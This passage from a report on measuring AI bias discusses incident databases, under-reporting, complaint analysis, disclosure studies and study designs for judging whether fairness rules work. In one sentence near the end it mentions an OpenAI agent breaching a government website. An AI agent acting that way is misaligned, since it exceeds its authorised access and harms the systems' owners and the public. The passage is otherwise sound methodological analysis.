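A fairness rule is meant to reduce the second, but it may also increase the third. Companies that have to test their systems find more problems, and journalists can write about the published results. In this invented example, a rule prevents a fifth of bias incidents:

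| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 80 |
| Share recorded | 10% | 25% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 20 |

The number of recorded incidents doubles although the rule reduces the actual number. The recorded number would fall only if the share of incidents recorded stayed below 12.5%. Comparing this place with a similar one that has no rule does not reduce the error. If the second place has 100 incidents and records 10 of them, the place with the rule appears to have twice as many incidents even though it has 20% fewer.

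The share of incidents that is recorded can also fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention inflates AIID's counts, but that journalists may stop covering individual incidents as AI becomes routine. If the share recorded dropped from 10% to 5%, the number of records would halve without any reduction in harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) similarly notes that incident reports in general usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur.

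Interpreting a count of incidents also requires knowing how many decisions the system made. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which American users sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the share fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures to the whole industry. For a hiring tool, the equivalent total would be the number of applicants it scored, which companies rarely publish.

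Self-driving cars allow a direct check of AIID, because California requires companies to report incidents involving them. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues divided the history of these incidents into phases, once using only AIID and once using the state's data. Agreement between the two versions was 0.062 on the same kind of scale, from chance to perfect agreement, so AIID alone was almost useless for following the trend. It is probably even less reliable for tracking bias, because an unfair rejection is much harder to notice than a crash.

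### Disparities that never become events

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of the cases reaching each filter got through, the database would contain 1.6% of all cases.

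Bias is especially likely to go unrecorded. The researchers give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and no one has identified the pattern by the time the lender replaces the model.

Even when a database includes a disparity, the incident count is a poor measure of its size. Nobody outside pymetrics could calculate the roughly 40,000 lost recommendations described earlier until researchers obtained the company's records. A database might count them all as one incident, the same as the wrongful arrest of one woman in Maryland.

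*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes finding such patterns by collecting individual complaints and checking whether one group submits more than its share. However, some groups complain more readily than others. Suppose the bank from the earlier loan example receives applications from 1,000 long-term residents and 1,000 recent immigrants, all of whom would repay. Its model rejects 150 residents and 270 immigrants. If one in five rejected residents complains but only one in ten rejected immigrants does, the bank receives 30 complaints from residents and 27 from immigrants. The model would then appear to treat residents slightly worse. If researchers knew that both groups were equally likely to complain, they could use the complaints to calculate a minimum size for the disparity.

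### Comparing companies with and without rules

No published study appears to compare rates of bias incidents in companies, sectors or countries with and without formal fairness rules. The closest study, by Allmendinger and colleagues, concerns American securities law, which requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks, including those from AI. The researchers matched 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved and checked whether each company disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

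For half of the incidents, the company had done neither. Disclosure has improved for discrimination and toxic content that affect groups or society, a category that excludes economic harm. Companies had not disclosed the risk type for 85% of these incidents before 2024, compared with 3% since.

This improvement is in what companies tell investors, and they may not treat people any differently. It began after the release of ChatGPT and coincided with new European laws and an American executive order on AI. The researchers cannot separate these influences, though they think a shock that affected all companies is a more likely cause than any single rule. Their sample includes only companies with at least one recorded incident, so it cannot show whether disclosure prevents incidents. Companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

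If a future study did find fewer incidents at companies that follow a fairness standard, those companies might simply have been more careful to begin with. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating how strong such a hidden difference would have to be to explain the whole result. If companies without the standard have R times the incident rate of the others, the answer is

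R + √(R × (R − 1)).

In the earlier example of certificates that had no effect, uncertified companies had 1.56 times the incident rate of certified ones. To explain that gap, a hidden trait would have to be about 2.5 times as common among uncertified companies and make an incident about 2.5 times as likely. Carelessness was 2.7 times as common among them and tripled the risk, so it was strong enough to explain the whole gap.

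### What better evidence would need

Researchers could avoid much of the detection problem by measuring disparities in deployed systems instead of counting incidents. They would need the number of decisions and the results for each group, from systems that a rule covers and from similar systems that it does not cover. The invented figures below are gaps in approval rates between two groups of applicants who would repay a loan.

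| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders the rule covers | 12 points | 7 points | −5 |
| Similar lenders it does not cover | 11 points | 9 points | −2 |

The gap shrank by two points even without the rule, so the rule's estimated effect is a three-point reduction. This assumes that the gap would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups of lenders. Researchers can test that assumption by measuring the gaps several times before the rule begins and checking whether they move together.

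The evidence would be stronger if the rule started at different times for different lenders. A legislature could apply it to large lenders in 2028, medium-sized ones in 2029 and small ones in 2030. If the gap shrank in each group only after that group's start date, a news story or a general improvement in software would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers should compare each group with lenders the rule does not yet cover. If they compared medium-sized lenders with large ones whose gaps were still shrinking because of the rule, they would underestimate its effect.

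A shared supplier can also hide the rule's effect. If one company sells the same model to every lender and corrects it when the rule first applies to large lenders, the gap shrinks at all of them at once. The study would then find little or no effect, even though the rule had worked. Existing state laws on AI in hiring only roughly match this design, because they differ in content as well as timing.

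Such a study is possible when the data exist, as they did for mine safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American mines in which injuries fell after companies had to include their safety records in financial filings. The rule covered only mines whose owners were registered with the securities regulator, and a separate agency already collected injury records from both these and other mines, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

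### Reporting duties that could supply the data

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities once its postponed duties begin. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so they could include illegal discrimination. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish the reports.

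The Act separately requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform after sale, and this duty looks more useful. The Act does not specify a method, but authorities could ask for the number of decisions and the results for each group. Providers may be able to calculate these figures under the amended privacy rules described earlier.

Other new reporting duties will probably add little to the record of bias incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to a handful of leading AI developers and concern catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over AI. Australia announced an AI regulator with mandatory incident reporting in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached a government website, so it is likely to prioritise security too. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its database. This should capture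 more bias cases, but the count would then rise even if such cases became no more frequent.

New York City's hiring audits contain selection rates by group, but these are hard to compare over time because of the problems described earlier, such as overwritten reports and missing version numbers. Mortgage lending has a better system. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most American mortgage lenders report each application to the government, with the outcome and the applicant's race and sex where known. Researchers could use these records to compare gaps in approval rates before and after a new rule, though they would need more information from lenders to tell how much an AI model had influenced each decision.
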